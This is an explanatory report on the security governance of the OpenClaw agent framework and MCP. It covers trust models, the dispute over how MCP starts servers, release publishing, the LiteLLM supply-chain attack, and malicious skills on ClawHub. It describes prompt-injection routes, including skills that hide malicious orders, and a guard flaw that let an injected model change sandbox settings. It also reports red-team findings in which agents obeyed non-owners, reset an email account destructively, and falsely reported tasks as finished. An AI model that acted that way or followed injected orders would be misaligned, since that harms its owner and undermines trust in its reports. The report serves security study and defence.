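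In September 2026, OpenClaw merged its first pull request from the account of Kip, an agent that runs on OpenClaw for Ben Welsh. The change stopped long names from overlapping a column on the control page, which a reviewer could confirm by looking at the screen. *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) lists four more pull requests awaiting review, including one that would change how OpenClaw publishes files for its Linux releases. Release scripts are sensitive, and the successful display fix is not evidence that a change to them is safe.

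## Who decides whether dangerous behaviour is a flaw or a feature?

A maintainer can reproduce a reported attack, agree that it would harm the user, and still close the report because the software did what the project intended. The project's written trust model defines which dangerous behaviour counts as intended. At OpenClaw, the maintainers write the trust model, choose the default settings, and rule on complaints about either.

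### One request under two trust models

Suppose Anna runs OpenClaw on her laptop and adds the agent to a Discord group so her friends can ask it about a holiday they are planning. One of them invites a guest, who asks the agent to post the tax return from Anna's documents folder. The agent posts it, and Anna reports a vulnerability.

Under OpenClaw's trust model, a maintainer would check whether the guest had bypassed a control. The guest did not bypass a login, because Anna had opened the agent to the whole group. She had not restricted the agent's tools there, so the request broke no policy. The sandbox was off by default, so the agent could read every file that Anna could. The maintainer would close the report. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority", which Anna had given the guest without realising it.

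The decision would have been the opposite if Anna had allowed only her named friends to message the agent and the guest had got in by copying a friend's display name, because the guest would then have bypassed a control. OpenClaw has fixed flaws of this kind in its connections to messaging apps.

A stricter trust model would separate the owner from everyone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) defines the owner as the person who sets up the agent and can change or revoke its permissions, and a non-owner as anyone else who interacts with it. Under this model, the posted tax return would be a flaw, because somebody without Anna's authority used her files. The framework would have to verify who sent each message and check that person's rights before every tool call.

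That is hard to build, because Anna's and the guest's messages end up in the same prompt and nobody can reliably tell which of them led to a particular tool call. The safest rule would limit the whole conversation to the rights of its least trusted member, but then Anna could not ask for her own files in that group either.

OpenClaw already has an optional setting that comes close. *Sandboxing* describes a "non-main" mode, which runs tools in a sandbox for group conversations but directly on the machine for the owner's main chat. Sandboxed tools have access to a separate workspace unless the owner shares more, so the guest's request would probably have failed.

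The two models differ mostly in who has to keep users apart. Under OpenClaw's model, Anna has to learn that she needs a separate agent for her friends. Under the stricter model, the maintainers have to build and defend a boundary between people who share an agent, which would do little for someone who never shares one.

A written trust model can also help people who report flaws. OpenClaw trusts the owner but not the language model, and it accepted in two published advisories that attackers could exploit this difference. OpenClaw's tool for changing settings had a guard to stop the language model from altering the owner's settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, the guard did not cover several of these settings, including the sandbox policy and the list of active plugins, so a language model manipulated by prompt injection could change them permanently.

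OpenClaw rated that flaw medium. It rated another flaw in the same guard high (OSV, *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, 2026), although only the owner's agent could reach the vulnerable tool. OpenClaw accepted these reports because the language model could cross a boundary that the project had set, which is not the case in reports that show only a prompt injection.

OpenClaw's maintainers can also reclassify a flaw as user error by changing the documentation, because the security policy excludes reports about using the program in ways the documentation advises against. Nobody has shown that they have done this to avoid a report, but an outsider who disagreed with the advice would have to argue with the people who wrote it.

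### The dispute over how MCP starts programs

Many agents connect to tools through a standard called MCP, in which the program that provides a tool is called a server. MCP has two standard ways to reach a server. In one, called STDIO, the agent framework starts the server on its own machine with a command stored in the framework's settings, then exchanges messages with it directly. MCP's official library runs this command and then waits for an answer. If the command opens a connection to an attacker instead of starting a server, it has already run by the time the library finds no valid server.

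The security company OX Security asked Anthropic to change this. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes four ways in which attackers could supply the command:

- through the web page of an agent framework, sometimes without logging in
- by getting round the protections of products that try to filter commands
- through a prompt injection in a code editor that uses AI
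- through a malicious server in a marketplace

Researchers at OX Security ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and nine of the 11 marketplaces they tried accepted their harmless test package. The company suggested that the libraries either run only approved commands or use "manifest-only execution", which presumably means running only commands that a server's package declares in advance.

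The best argument for OX Security's request is that one change in the libraries would reach every project that uses them, while the alternative depends on thousands of developers who may not know about the danger. The company's own list of ten affected products supports this. It marked only three as patched when it published in April 2026, after a campaign that had begun in November (MCPProxy, 2026).

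On the other side, STDIO is meant to start local programs. Penligent, another security company, points out that programming tools have started other programs in this way for decades. In its view, the danger begins when a product lets a user, a language model or a marketplace choose the program, which would be the product's mistake. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives Anthropic's strongest technical argument, that filtering the commands would either break STDIO or move the attack one layer down.

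A software developer explained the second half of that dilemma in a comment on the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Whoever publishes a malicious server controls both the command and the program it starts, so if the library allowed only harmless-looking commands, the attacker would put the malicious code in the program.

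This argument is convincing for marketplaces but not for web pages, where a visitor can supply a command without having installed anything. A list of approved commands would help there, though less than OX Security implies. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had such a list, and OX Security bypassed it using the options of npx and npm, common tools that can download and run other people's code. A list without npx and npm would break many legitimate servers.

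OX Security also overstates the danger by saying that every system using the libraries is exposed. Its figure of 150 million counts downloads rather than people, and a program is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command. The libraries could still have protected inexperienced developers, for example by refusing commands that don't come from a fixed settings file unless the developer explicitly allowed them.

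Anthropic made the decision. It had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation four months earlier, but according to Tom's Hardware it was still responsible for maintaining the libraries, and OX Security sent its request to Anthropic. The foundation could not overrule the decision, but MCP's core maintainers could have taken up the question.

Neither OX Security nor Tom's Hardware mentions a formal proposal or a vote, so it is unclear whether the core maintainers considered the change as a group. A proposal would have produced a public record of the reasons and objections. Instead, VentureBeat could attribute only the word "expected" directly to Anthropic. OX Security reports that Anthropic gave it a fuller explanation, that STDIO is a secure default and developers must check their own inputs. Anthropic also updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO, which the researchers considered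 ineffective.

Anyone, including OX Security, can reopen the matter through MCP's proposal process, but either lead maintainer could veto the proposal, and both work at Anthropic. OX Security instead asked the makers of individual products for fixes, obtained CVE numbers for those products and published its findings. This led to some fixes but did not change the original decision.

### "Agents of Chaos"

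In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a cloud service) and could send email, talk on Discord and run any command. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, revealed sensitive information or reported that they had finished tasks when they had not.

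In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, a colleague's agent, to keep a fictional password secret, and later told it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under further pressure, it proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher, rather than its owner, to confirm. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

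Steinberger replied on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, switched off guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as though ordinary users would get the same. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent" and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools. Steinberger advised groups and companies to use separate agents and turn on the sandbox. Under this model, Ash's owner was at fault for letting other people talk to Ash.

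Shapira and colleagues have since conceded part of this. They write in the revised text that allowing unrestricted commands and setting no limits on tools departed from the default settings. They add that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. In the February version, they listed the same permissions among their own choices but did not explain that OpenClaw advises against such a setup. A careful reader could have noticed that the agents were unusually powerful, but would not have learned that OpenClaw refuses to support the whole arrangement.

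Steinberger's complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw leaves it off by default. In a normal installation at about that time, commands also ran with the full permissions of the user's account. A user who installed OpenClaw and added it to a busy Discord channel would therefore have had much of the setup Steinberger objected to. The experiment was safer than a normal installation in one respect, because its agents ran on separate virtual machines rather than on computers full of personal files.

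The strongest defence of the study is that people will share agents whatever the documentation advises, and OpenClaw has a setting that opens an agent to anyone. The researchers wanted to show which failures can happen, and one example of each is enough to do that. Some of those failures would also happen with better settings. A sandbox might have prevented Ash from resetting its mail, but it would not stop an agent from reporting success when it has failed.

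The study can't show how often these behaviours occur. It also includes failed attacks, such as one in which an agent refused to help fake an email. Repeating the attacks on agents with default settings, and again with the recommended ones, would show how much of the dangerous behaviour came from the researchers' choices. But it would not settle whether a project should be responsible for how people actually use its software or only for the uses it supports.

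### OpenClaw 2.0 and its default settings

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) counts more than 16,000 pull requests by 933 contributors, roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. The table combines settings from the release notes, the trust model, the sandboxing documentation and *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026).

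| Behaviour | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Installing on a network without a login | Blocked | Strangers can't reach a gateway that its owner forgot to protect. |
| Enrolling browsers automatically through a trusted intermediary | Off | The owner must choose to allow it. |
| Enrolling the owner's other machines after an identity check | On | Owners who want to approve each machine must turn it off. |
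| Letting agents on one gateway read one another's conversations | On | Unless it runs in a sandbox, one team member's agent can read everyone else's transcripts. |
| Asking before running commands on the user's machine | Off | The agent can act at once, including on a malicious instruction. |
| Running tools in a sandbox | Off | Tools can reach whatever the user's account can. |

OpenClaw's trust model starts with deciding who may talk to the agent. The framework is therefore fairly strict about access and permissive about what happens afterwards.

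The sandbox is older than version 2.0, and OpenClaw's documentation describes it as optional and off by default. There is a good case for this. The usual sandbox needs Docker, a program that runs software in closed containers. The containers start without network access, so installing further software fails. They don't receive the user's stored keys, and the standard container lacks Node, a program that some skills need. A person who can't code might get repeated errors on the first evening and turn the sandbox off for good. An agent in a closed container also can't tidy the user's real files, which may be why the user installed the agent.

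Like OpenClaw users, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to turn on the sandbox for commands themselves, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how to "fix what it breaks".

The first argument against OpenClaw's default of running commands outside a sandbox is prompt injection. The security policy justifies this default by assuming a single trusted user, but a malicious email can reach an agent even if only its owner can message it. The trust model also tells users to assume that the language model "can be manipulated" and to limit the damage. With the sandbox off and no approval step, the damage can extend to everything the user's account can access.

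A compromise would be to make "non-main" the default. Anna's friends and their guest would then work in a sandbox, while she could still use her own files in her main chat. Only people who put an agent in a group would have to deal with Docker. But this default would not protect Anna from a malicious email that the agent read in her main chat.

Version 2.0 strengthened the limits for people who use them. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), an approval now applies to the exact command that the user saw, and if the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed. Users can give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can grant full access. Existing sessions without such a setting keep their old behaviour, so users who upgraded without changing their settings got little of this protection.

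The release also made it harder to assume a single trusted user. Several people can now work in the same session, and Rudolph suggests sharing OpenClaw with "your family or team". Owners can decide who may read, suggest or take part, but Pogorelec notes that the project does not treat these controls as a security boundary. If a colleague got past one of them, maintainers could still close the report by arguing that people who share a gateway trust one another. That assumption may suit a family, but it suits a company less well because staff change and some leave on bad terms.

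### Who can challenge a default

In all these cases, the people who control the code chose a default whose risk mostly falls on others. Neither users nor the developers who rely on MCP's libraries had a vote. Company-run agents work the same way. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode, which controls when the agent asks before acting (Anthropic, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*, 2026).

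Letting a few people decide is defensible, because a program needs consistent settings and most users don't want to debate them. But it also gives some complaints more weight than others, because users whose installation breaks tend to complain at once, while those with an unsafe setting may never notice it. Before version 2.0, according to TechSpot, complaints centred on stability problems, such as gateways that failed to start after an update.

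OpenClaw explains some of its security decisions better than others. Its trust model gives specific reasons why automatically enrolling an owner's other machines is safe. OpenClaw checks that the new machine holds the right key, accepts only addresses on private networks and lets the owner switch the feature off. Critics can test each of these claims. The security policy justifies the sandbox decision with little more than a sentence about the single trusted user. It doesn't mention the trouble with Docker, which is probably the better argument, or explain why the project did not choose "non-main" instead.

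Part of the reason is that a decision to leave a setting alone produces no pull request, so it gets no entry in release notes like those for version 2.0, which link hundreds of changes to the discussions behind them. OpenClaw usually has to warn users when it tightens a default, but users get no notice when it keeps a risky one. In March 2026, for example, it listed among its "breaking" changes a rule that the installer would refuse a plugin if a scan found critical danger, unless the user explicitly overrode the refusal (OpenClaw, 2026).

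People who report vulnerabilities have few ways to contest a decision. OpenClaw's trust model gives them an email address and promises credit, but describes no way to appeal against a closed report. Rudolph invites users to complain on Discord when the project gets something wrong, but nobody there has a duty to reconsider a decision. Skill authors are better off. In one month OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, about 460 of them requests from authors whose skills an automatic scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious. Those authors knew about the mistake at once and had a reason to pursue it, whereas the users who would suffer from a wrongly closed vulnerability report usually don't know the report exists.

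OpenClaw's developers wrote its defaults for one person with one agent, but they now encourage people to share agents. That gives them as good a reason to reconsider the defaults as Python's developers had with website certificates.

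## Who is trusted to merge code, publish releases and admit add-ons?

The people who set OpenClaw's defaults had been given the right to change its code. Projects usually grant such rights in steps, from proposing changes to merging them and publishing releases. On a marketplace such as ClawHub, moderators also decide which add-ons users can find. At each step the project relies on evidence that a person is trustworthy, and an attacker can fake that evidence or steal a trusted person's account.

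| Role | What it allows | Usual evidence of trust | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Proposing changes | An account, sometimes of a minimum age | Register accounts early |
| Reviewer | Sorting reports, commenting on changes and sometimes approving them | Merged changes and helpful comments | Copy other people's changes and let a model write the comments |
| Maintainer | Merging changes | Months of useful work and a recommendation | Do the useful work, as the XZ Utils attacker did |
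| Release manager | Publishing versions | Standing in the project, then a password or key | Steal the key |
| Add-on moderator | Hiding, restoring or removing add-ons | A job with the project or one of its partners | Take over a moderator's account |

### Merge badges at OpenClaw

People copied others' pull requests at OpenClaw because maintainers trusted badges that showed merge counts. Vincent Koc told GitHub that the copiers wanted to "build credibility". The team had to work out which pull request was the original. Steinberger also described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product.

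A reviewer can't tell from the code that someone is copying other people's changes to farm merges, because a copy of a good change is also a good change. A duplicate doesn't prove bad intent either, since people who use the same coding agents often submit the same fix. Farming merges also takes little effort. If copies were merged at the 18.6% rate that Bathija found for frequent contributors, 50 copies would produce about nine merges.

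GitHub's account includes no case of anyone gaining merge rights this way, but merges also mattered for promotion. In March 2026 OpenClaw asked would-be maintainers to email links to their pull requests on the project and to other open-source work. Links are better evidence than a count because a maintainer can read the discussion under each one. Having the applicant explain a change in conversation would be better still.

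Several current maintainers became known through conversation or a specific piece of work. Brad Groux offered to connect OpenClaw to Microsoft Teams, and Val Alexander answered users' questions in voice chat. This kind of reputation takes longer to fake than a badge. But it depends on who happens to be noticed, and a busy founder can't get to know hundreds of people.

### MCP's contributor ladder

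The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) call their written requirements for each role a contributor ladder, a design they borrowed from Kubernetes. The table lists the current rules, including what happens to people who become inactive.

| Role | Minimum time | Who must agree | After inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 2–3 months of active work | Two sponsors from different organisations, or one core or lead maintainer; no member objects within 7 days | May lose the role after 3 months |
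| Maintainer | 6 more months | One sponsor, then the core maintainers | May lose the role and merge rights after 6 months |
| Core maintainer | By invitation, normally after 6 months as a maintainer | Core maintainers nominate and leads approve, or leads appoint directly | Leads may remove them after 6 months |
| Lead maintainer | No way to apply | The remaining lead chooses a successor | No specific rule |

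Members must have had at least one contribution accepted and must protect their GitHub accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Maintainers must have taken charge of something concrete, such as a library or a working group, and completed training in security and governance. Each nomination is a public issue with links to the person's work, so anyone can later check why the project trusted them.

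The Model Context Protocol project says the minimum times keep people from gaining power too quickly, since patterns of behaviour only become visible over months. Together they require at least eight months before anyone can merge code. That wait would have stopped the stranger who gained control of event-stream with an email, but not the XZ Utils attacker, who published a first release more than 13 months after sending a first patch.

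MCP adopted its two-sponsor rule to limit employers' influence, but the published rules describe no check on where a sponsor works. The rule also means an attacker must win over two people instead of one. Documentation, community work and code all count equally towards promotion, which is fair to people who don't program but means somebody could earn merge rights before anyone has seen how carefully they review code. MCP limits this risk by giving maintainers merge rights only in their own area.

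The rules on inactivity matter because an attacker who takes over a forgotten account may go unnoticed for longer. A maintainer who returns after losing the role must repeat the training. But removing inactive maintainers is optional and follows a review, so it depends on somebody checking the list. OpenClaw's foundation has announced no inactivity rule, and 13 of the 45 people on the project's access roster were not active on the day in May when it counted them. Inactivity on a single day is normal, but each unused account is another one that an attacker could steal.

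MCP's minimum times would not have suited OpenClaw in its first year. If OpenClaw had applied them from its release on 24 November 2025, nobody except Steinberger could have merged a change before late July 2026 without an exception, but the flood of pull requests arrived in February. A young project has to trust people it barely knows, so it has more reason to limit what each of them can change.

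The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also allows only members to open pull requests on the text of the standard. Everyone else is asked to describe the problem in an issue, which a member may then take up. The libraries have their own rules.

### From one publisher to two

Merged code reaches users only after someone builds a release and uploads it to the package registry that users install from, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone who can upload the project's releases can therefore deliver code to users without merging it.

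Steinberger used to publish all of OpenClaw's releases alone. Now another employee of the foundation shares the work, and OpenClaw says each release is "scripted, gated and signed off". A script runs the steps in the same order each time, so nobody can forget one. The gates are automatic checks that block the release if any of them fails, is missing or stops early. OpenClaw allows exceptions only for certain tests that rely on outside services, such as Telegram or a model provider, and treats any new exception as a policy change that requires review.

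The post's phrase "signed off" suggests some approval, but it is unclear whose, or whether both people have to approve a release. If either can publish alone, releases can continue when Steinberger is ill or asleep, but attackers have a second account to target. If both must approve, an attacker needs to control two accounts.

MCP has a backup of this kind. The core maintainers elect a primary and a secondary release manager, and the secondary takes over the next release. The secondary helps with the queue of proposals and the handover notes, but their approval is not required. A separate rule provides a check by requiring the core maintainers' approval for any further change once the project has frozen a release.

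Requiring two people to approve every release would stop a tired or dishonest person, or someone who had stolen one account, from publishing alone. It would also give the first approver a reason to explain anything unusual to the second.

Such a rule does little about flaws that the project has already merged. At OpenClaw's autumn rate of 519 pull requests a day, a weekly release would contain about 3,600 changes, too many for the second person to reread before signing. That person can still check that the tests passed and that the package matches the public code. Comparing the package with the code matters because the XZ Utils attacker hid part of the backdoor only in the release files.

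The approval must also come from a person. In June 2026 OpenClaw's publishing workflow automatically approved any release gates that its credentials allowed. This saves maintainers routine steps, but anyone who controlled the workflow would get the same approvals.

OpenClaw also uses coding agents for releases. An April 2026 copy of its instructions for them, skills.sh's *OpenClaw Release Maintainer*, requires the agent to ask permission before publishing anything. This rule depends on the model obeying it, but a separate safeguard does not. Labelling a version in the code doesn't publish it, because publishing must be started manually.

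### How attackers published LiteLLM without its maintainers

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. Several agent projects depend on it, including CrewAI and OpenHands, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's account of how they did it, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds details of the malicious versions:

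1. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing which version of it to use. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and the build system ran the malicious copy.
2. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the permanent keys for publishing releases. The malicious scanner gave the attackers access to those keys.
3. On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed shortly by 1.82.8. They did not use LiteLLM's release workflow at all.
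4. The malicious versions searched users' machines for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a server whose address looked like LiteLLM's.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attack began with a key exposed through Trivy. The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected people was certainly smaller. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer estimate is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the registry.

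Most people who installed the malicious version of LiteLLM had not chosen it. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. LiteLLM warned that users of agent frameworks and MCP servers might have received the malicious version without knowing they used LiteLLM. The project's own Docker package was safe because it specified exact versions.

The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's public repository, so code review could not have caught it. Requiring two approvals in LiteLLM's workflow would also have failed, because a stolen key could publish without going through it. Such a rule works only if it covers every route by which a file can reach the registry.

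PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system in which a build workflow uses a short-lived key instead of a permanent one. Projects can combine this with a GitHub setting that requires a person to approve each publication. They also need to delete their old keys, because an attacker can still use them. ClawHub offers a similar system for plugins, but a plugin's first publication and releases triggered automatically by a version label still need a permanent key, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*.

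Registries can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Willison (2026) quotes a July announcement that PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. Until then, an attacker with a stolen key could have added a malicious file to an old version that cautious users trusted. PyPI had no sign that anyone had tried. The rule would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, which used new versions.

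LiteLLM paused releases until it published a clean version on 30 March. In the meantime it replaced its keys, began separating tests and scans from publishing, and started moving to temporary credentials. A six-day pause is a small disruption after a theft like this, though it would also have delayed any urgent fix. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that recent attacks on other projects had led them to use fewer outside packages in their core program and to get to know the people who maintain the rest.

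### Who can publish on ClawHub

Users of an agent framework also install code that its maintainers did not write. A skill on ClawHub is a folder containing a file of instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts for it to run. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes attacks that put harmful code in a skill's scripts from those that put harmful orders in its instructions. In the paper's example, a skill that summarises spreadsheets includes a malicious order disguised as a data-checking step. A conventional virus scanner could miss this skill, because it looks for harmful programs and the skill might not contain any.

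ClawHub still requires little evidence that publishers are trustworthy. A community guide on ClawHub reproduces an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old, so the project seems to have doubled its earlier one-week minimum. The longer wait hardly affects an attacker who registers accounts a month ahead.

The first large attack showed how weak the other signals were. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security company Koi Security disclosed a campaign called ClawHavoc on 1 February. By 5 February, researchers at Antiy, another security company, had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings so that the fakes ranked above the real ones. The malicious skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets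 and keys for AI services.

OpenClaw has since tightened its rules. A plugin whose name includes an organisation's name must come from an account with access to that organisation, so a stranger can't publish under "@openclaw". Skill authors can't add labels such as "verified", "official" or "trusted". These rules stop some impersonation, but a new publisher with an unremarkable name looks the same as any other.

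In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would scan every skill. At first, skills went online before the scan, and ClawHub blocked those rated malicious but kept suspicious ones available with a warning. Now a release stays out of search and can't be installed until the checks finish, and ClawHub does not publish it if the checks fail repeatedly or time out. This prevents attackers from reaching users during the scan, but it also delays honest authors, including those with an urgent fix.

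The current audit uses three tools. SkillSpector and A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent, produce findings that OpenClaw's own ClawScan then considers. ClawScan looks for a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and what it can do, so it doesn't treat a skill as malicious just because it is powerful. A social media posting tool may ask for account access, for example, but a calculator should not. A.I.G can't read compiled Python code, and ClawHub currently rejects any skill that contains it. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that a "Pass" is no guarantee.

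### How many add-ons are malicious

About 1% of skills on ClawHub were malicious in April 2026, according to the best measurement. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used a program to pick out 2,473 suspects from the 66,157 skills that were public on 20 April, then confirmed 627 as malicious (0.95% of all the skills) by running tests and reading the suspects by hand. A few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. The true number was probably higher, because the study did not check the skills that its program had passed.

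Other estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.2% to 20%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, and a Cisco figure of more than 800 on ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the marketplace. The Cisco figure implies that ClawHub then had only about 4,000 skills, and by April it had more than sixteen times as many. The malicious share therefore fell partly because the marketplace grew, and one account can change it by uploading hundreds of skills.

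ClawHub has removed most of the skills that the April study identified. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and ClawHub had marked 19 of those as malicious and four as suspicious. However, the researchers found all 627 on the public marketplace more than two months after scanning began. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

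Users can't make up for these misses by checking a skill's reputation, because most skills have none. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 78% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had no stars and no comments. Among the skills whose text they could read, 85% showed signs of needing sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network. That is normal for useful tools, but it means a user who installs an unreviewed skill is usually trusting a stranger with those powers.

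### What scanners miss and the cost of false alarms

Xiong and Zhang also compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed at the time: one that used a language model, one that searched for known patterns, and VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

Two people with security experience labelled 180 skills, without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which scanner was right. They flagged any skill that a person ought to look at more closely, not only those that seemed malicious. The table compares the scanners' results with their labels.

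| Scanner | Skills of concern that it flagged | Its flags that were justified | Sound skills that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Pattern search | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |

Even among skills that no scanner flagged, the two reviewers thought about a quarter needed a closer look. These rates come from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could verify, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace. OpenClaw has also changed its scanners since. But the rates show why the marketplace can't simply combine the scanners' results. If it trusted only skills that all three had cleared, it would still let some bad ones through and would hold back more than a third of the catalogue.

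The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. A user who sees a warning on every third skill has little reason to take the next warning seriously. But removing the warnings would hide the ones that matter, and blocking every suspicious skill would also block the work of thousands of honest authors.

OpenClaw's moderators closed more than 700 moderation issues in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals against false alarms. If each appeal took ten minutes, together they took about two weeks of one person's work. Moderators could have spent that time checking skills that no scanner had flagged, or looking for links between the accounts that publish them.

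Attackers can also exploit appeals. Because so many complaints about false alarms are justified, a moderator may start to approve them quickly, and an attacker can write a convincing one. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how authors can recover a blocked listing or a banned account, but not how the project chooses its moderators or whether a second person checks their decisions. Restoring a malicious skill exposes users much as merging malicious code does, so decisions to restore skills deserve a similar check, at least for skills that run commands or handle passwords.

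## Which arrangements could keep releases fast and security review intact?

Checking restored skills more carefully would take time from the same few people who handle vulnerability reports, sensitive changes and releases. Merging less and releasing slowly could protect their time, but slower fixes would leave users exposed for longer. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation and the CNCF, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) expect companies facing the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines to fork projects that respond too slowly. Users would then struggle to tell which copy has the fixes.

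Six arrangements might let a project release quickly and still review security carefully: strict review for sensitive code only, a security team that can stop a release, a smaller core, a slower release channel beside the fast one, written proposals for changes to defaults, and paid reviewers. OpenClaw already has at least part of each.

### Strict review for sensitive code, quick merging for the rest

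The project first lists its sensitive files and the people who own them. On GitHub it can do this in a file called CODEOWNERS. A change then goes through four steps:

1. A program compares the files in the change with the list and gives the whole change the highest risk level it finds.
2. A low-risk change merges once it passes the tests and an automatic review.
3. For a sensitive change, the contributor has to supply more evidence, such as test results, known limitations and a statement that a person has checked the work.
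4. GitHub asks the owners to review the sensitive change. If the project has turned on the relevant setting, nobody can merge it until an owner approves.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* that projects keep all these rules in one file that both people and coding agents can read. Their prototype rates documentation as low risk, tests and minor settings as medium, the program's main logic as high, and login code, dependencies, build workflows and security settings as critical. Of the 50 GitHub projects they audited in June 2026, five had some rule for classifying contributions by risk, and none had a complete arrangement of this kind.

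Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people, who each reviewed five invented changes with the help of AI agents. Reviewers gave the change the project's own risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the extra material, compared with 15 of 37 without it. However, the extra material included a summary of the risks, so the test mostly shows that reviewers can use a label they are given. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that their file can't stop a contributor from inventing evidence.

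The best evidence on quick merging comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes with no human review. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest estimated risk qualify, but the limit is 50% for some trusted automated sources. Approved changes from bots wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

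RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Its changes were reversed a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so it would have a lower incident rate even if its review caught nothing. Incidents also include only problems that Meta noticed, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible as written and probably means that other changes took several times as long.

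An agent framework can copy only part of this. Meta's code authors are employees with a work history, and an automated source must have caused no incidents for 60 days before RADAR merges its work. A public project deals with strangers, who can build a false record of merges. Adams and colleagues also exclude Meta's own open-source code from RADAR.

Naming owners does not ensure that they review anything. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) studied 844,492 pull requests in 222 popular projects with CODEOWNERS files. An owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of them. Some pull requests touched no owned file, but owners merged only about a fifth of those that touched one. The study did not check which projects required owner approval, a stronger measure than naming owners, so its figures do not show how well that requirement works.

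About 79% of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. That may be a problem, since reviewers in Chromium OS were better at catching flaws in files they had reviewed before. There is little sign that naming owners slowed projects down. Merge times grew more slowly than before or fell after projects named owners, though Lulla and colleagues had no comparison group.

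OpenClaw gave security staff ownership of sensitive paths early on, in a 14 March change by Vincent Koc to its *Repository Guidelines* (2026). It also steered coding agents away from those paths. The change notes show that Koc broadened the list of owned files and then narrowed the part covering build workflows, so the right boundary was probably not obvious.

### A worked example with invented numbers

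Suppose a project receives 400 changes a day and has six people qualified to review them for security. Each can do eight careful reviews a day, so the team can do 48. If the team tried to review every change, its backlog would grow by 352 a day and reach almost 2,500 within a week.

Now suppose that 10% of the changes touch sensitive paths and only those need a security review. The team then has 40 reviews to do each day, or 83% of its capacity. A queue still forms on busy days, because changes don't arrive evenly and some take much longer to review than others.

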